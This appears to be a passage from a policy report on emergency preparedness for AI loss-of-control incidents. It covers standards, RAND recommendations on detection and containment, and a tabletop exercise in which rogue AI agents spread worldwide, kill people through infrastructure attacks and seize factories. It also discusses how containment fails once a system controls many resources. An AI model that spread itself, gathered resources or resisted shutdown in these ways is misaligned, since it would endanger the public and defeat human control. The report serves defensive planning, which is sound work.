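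International standards go into more technical detail. Sharma and Pursiainen cite two documents from the standards body ISO, one on non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment and one on handing control back to a person. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. An American power company could therefore ignore CISA's advice, give an agent direct control of its breakers, and still comply with PRC-005.

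### When prevention fails

Governments have done much less to prepare for an AI system that is already causing harm. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, points out that reporting an incident differs from responding to it, and that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China has gone further in its written policies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

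RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found no agreed threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers set rules for escalating warnings and rehearse them. Such rules are meant to prevent lapses like OpenAI's failure to connect the messages its staff saw in May 2026 with the server outage in July.

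Somani and colleagues also want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system has gained control of many resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, the only useful work is restricting beforehand what an AI system could attack.

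Containment is easier if operators can switch off one system without switching off everything around it. Jackson points out that a data centre may run AI systems for many customers, and its operator would find it hard to identify the one causing trouble. Shutting down the whole building might also stop a hospital's records system. Jackson recommends that data centres develop ways to act selectively.

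RAND tested how American officials might handle a much worse case. It ran a two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players acted as senior national security officials advising the president. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that were spreading around the world and taking control of factories.

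The players' main difficulty was identifying the cause. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both. They also wanted a way to determine whether an AI system had caused the harm by accident.

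Some measures, which the players called no-regret options, made sense whatever the cause. They included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The ground stop of November 2026 supports this approach, because L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking two sites long before anyone agreed on an explanation.

The players had trouble turning the no-regret options into orders. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. In all four runs they wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but they thought the government could do little to shut them down selectively. Private companies own most of the equipment, and much of it comes from abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, while others worried about the effects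 on security and civil rights.

These findings show what a group of informed people would want in a crisis, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the measures work. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The scenario was also more extreme than most of the accidents covered in this report, which would involve one company's system that an operator could usually switch off without the president's involvement.

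Players in one run pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks the government needed to coordinate its response. Smaller accidents can disrupt communication too, as when the fault behind the ground stop disrupted air traffic controllers' radios. A power company could prepare for this by giving its crews radios that don't depend on the agent's network and keeping printed copies of the last relay settings an engineer approved.
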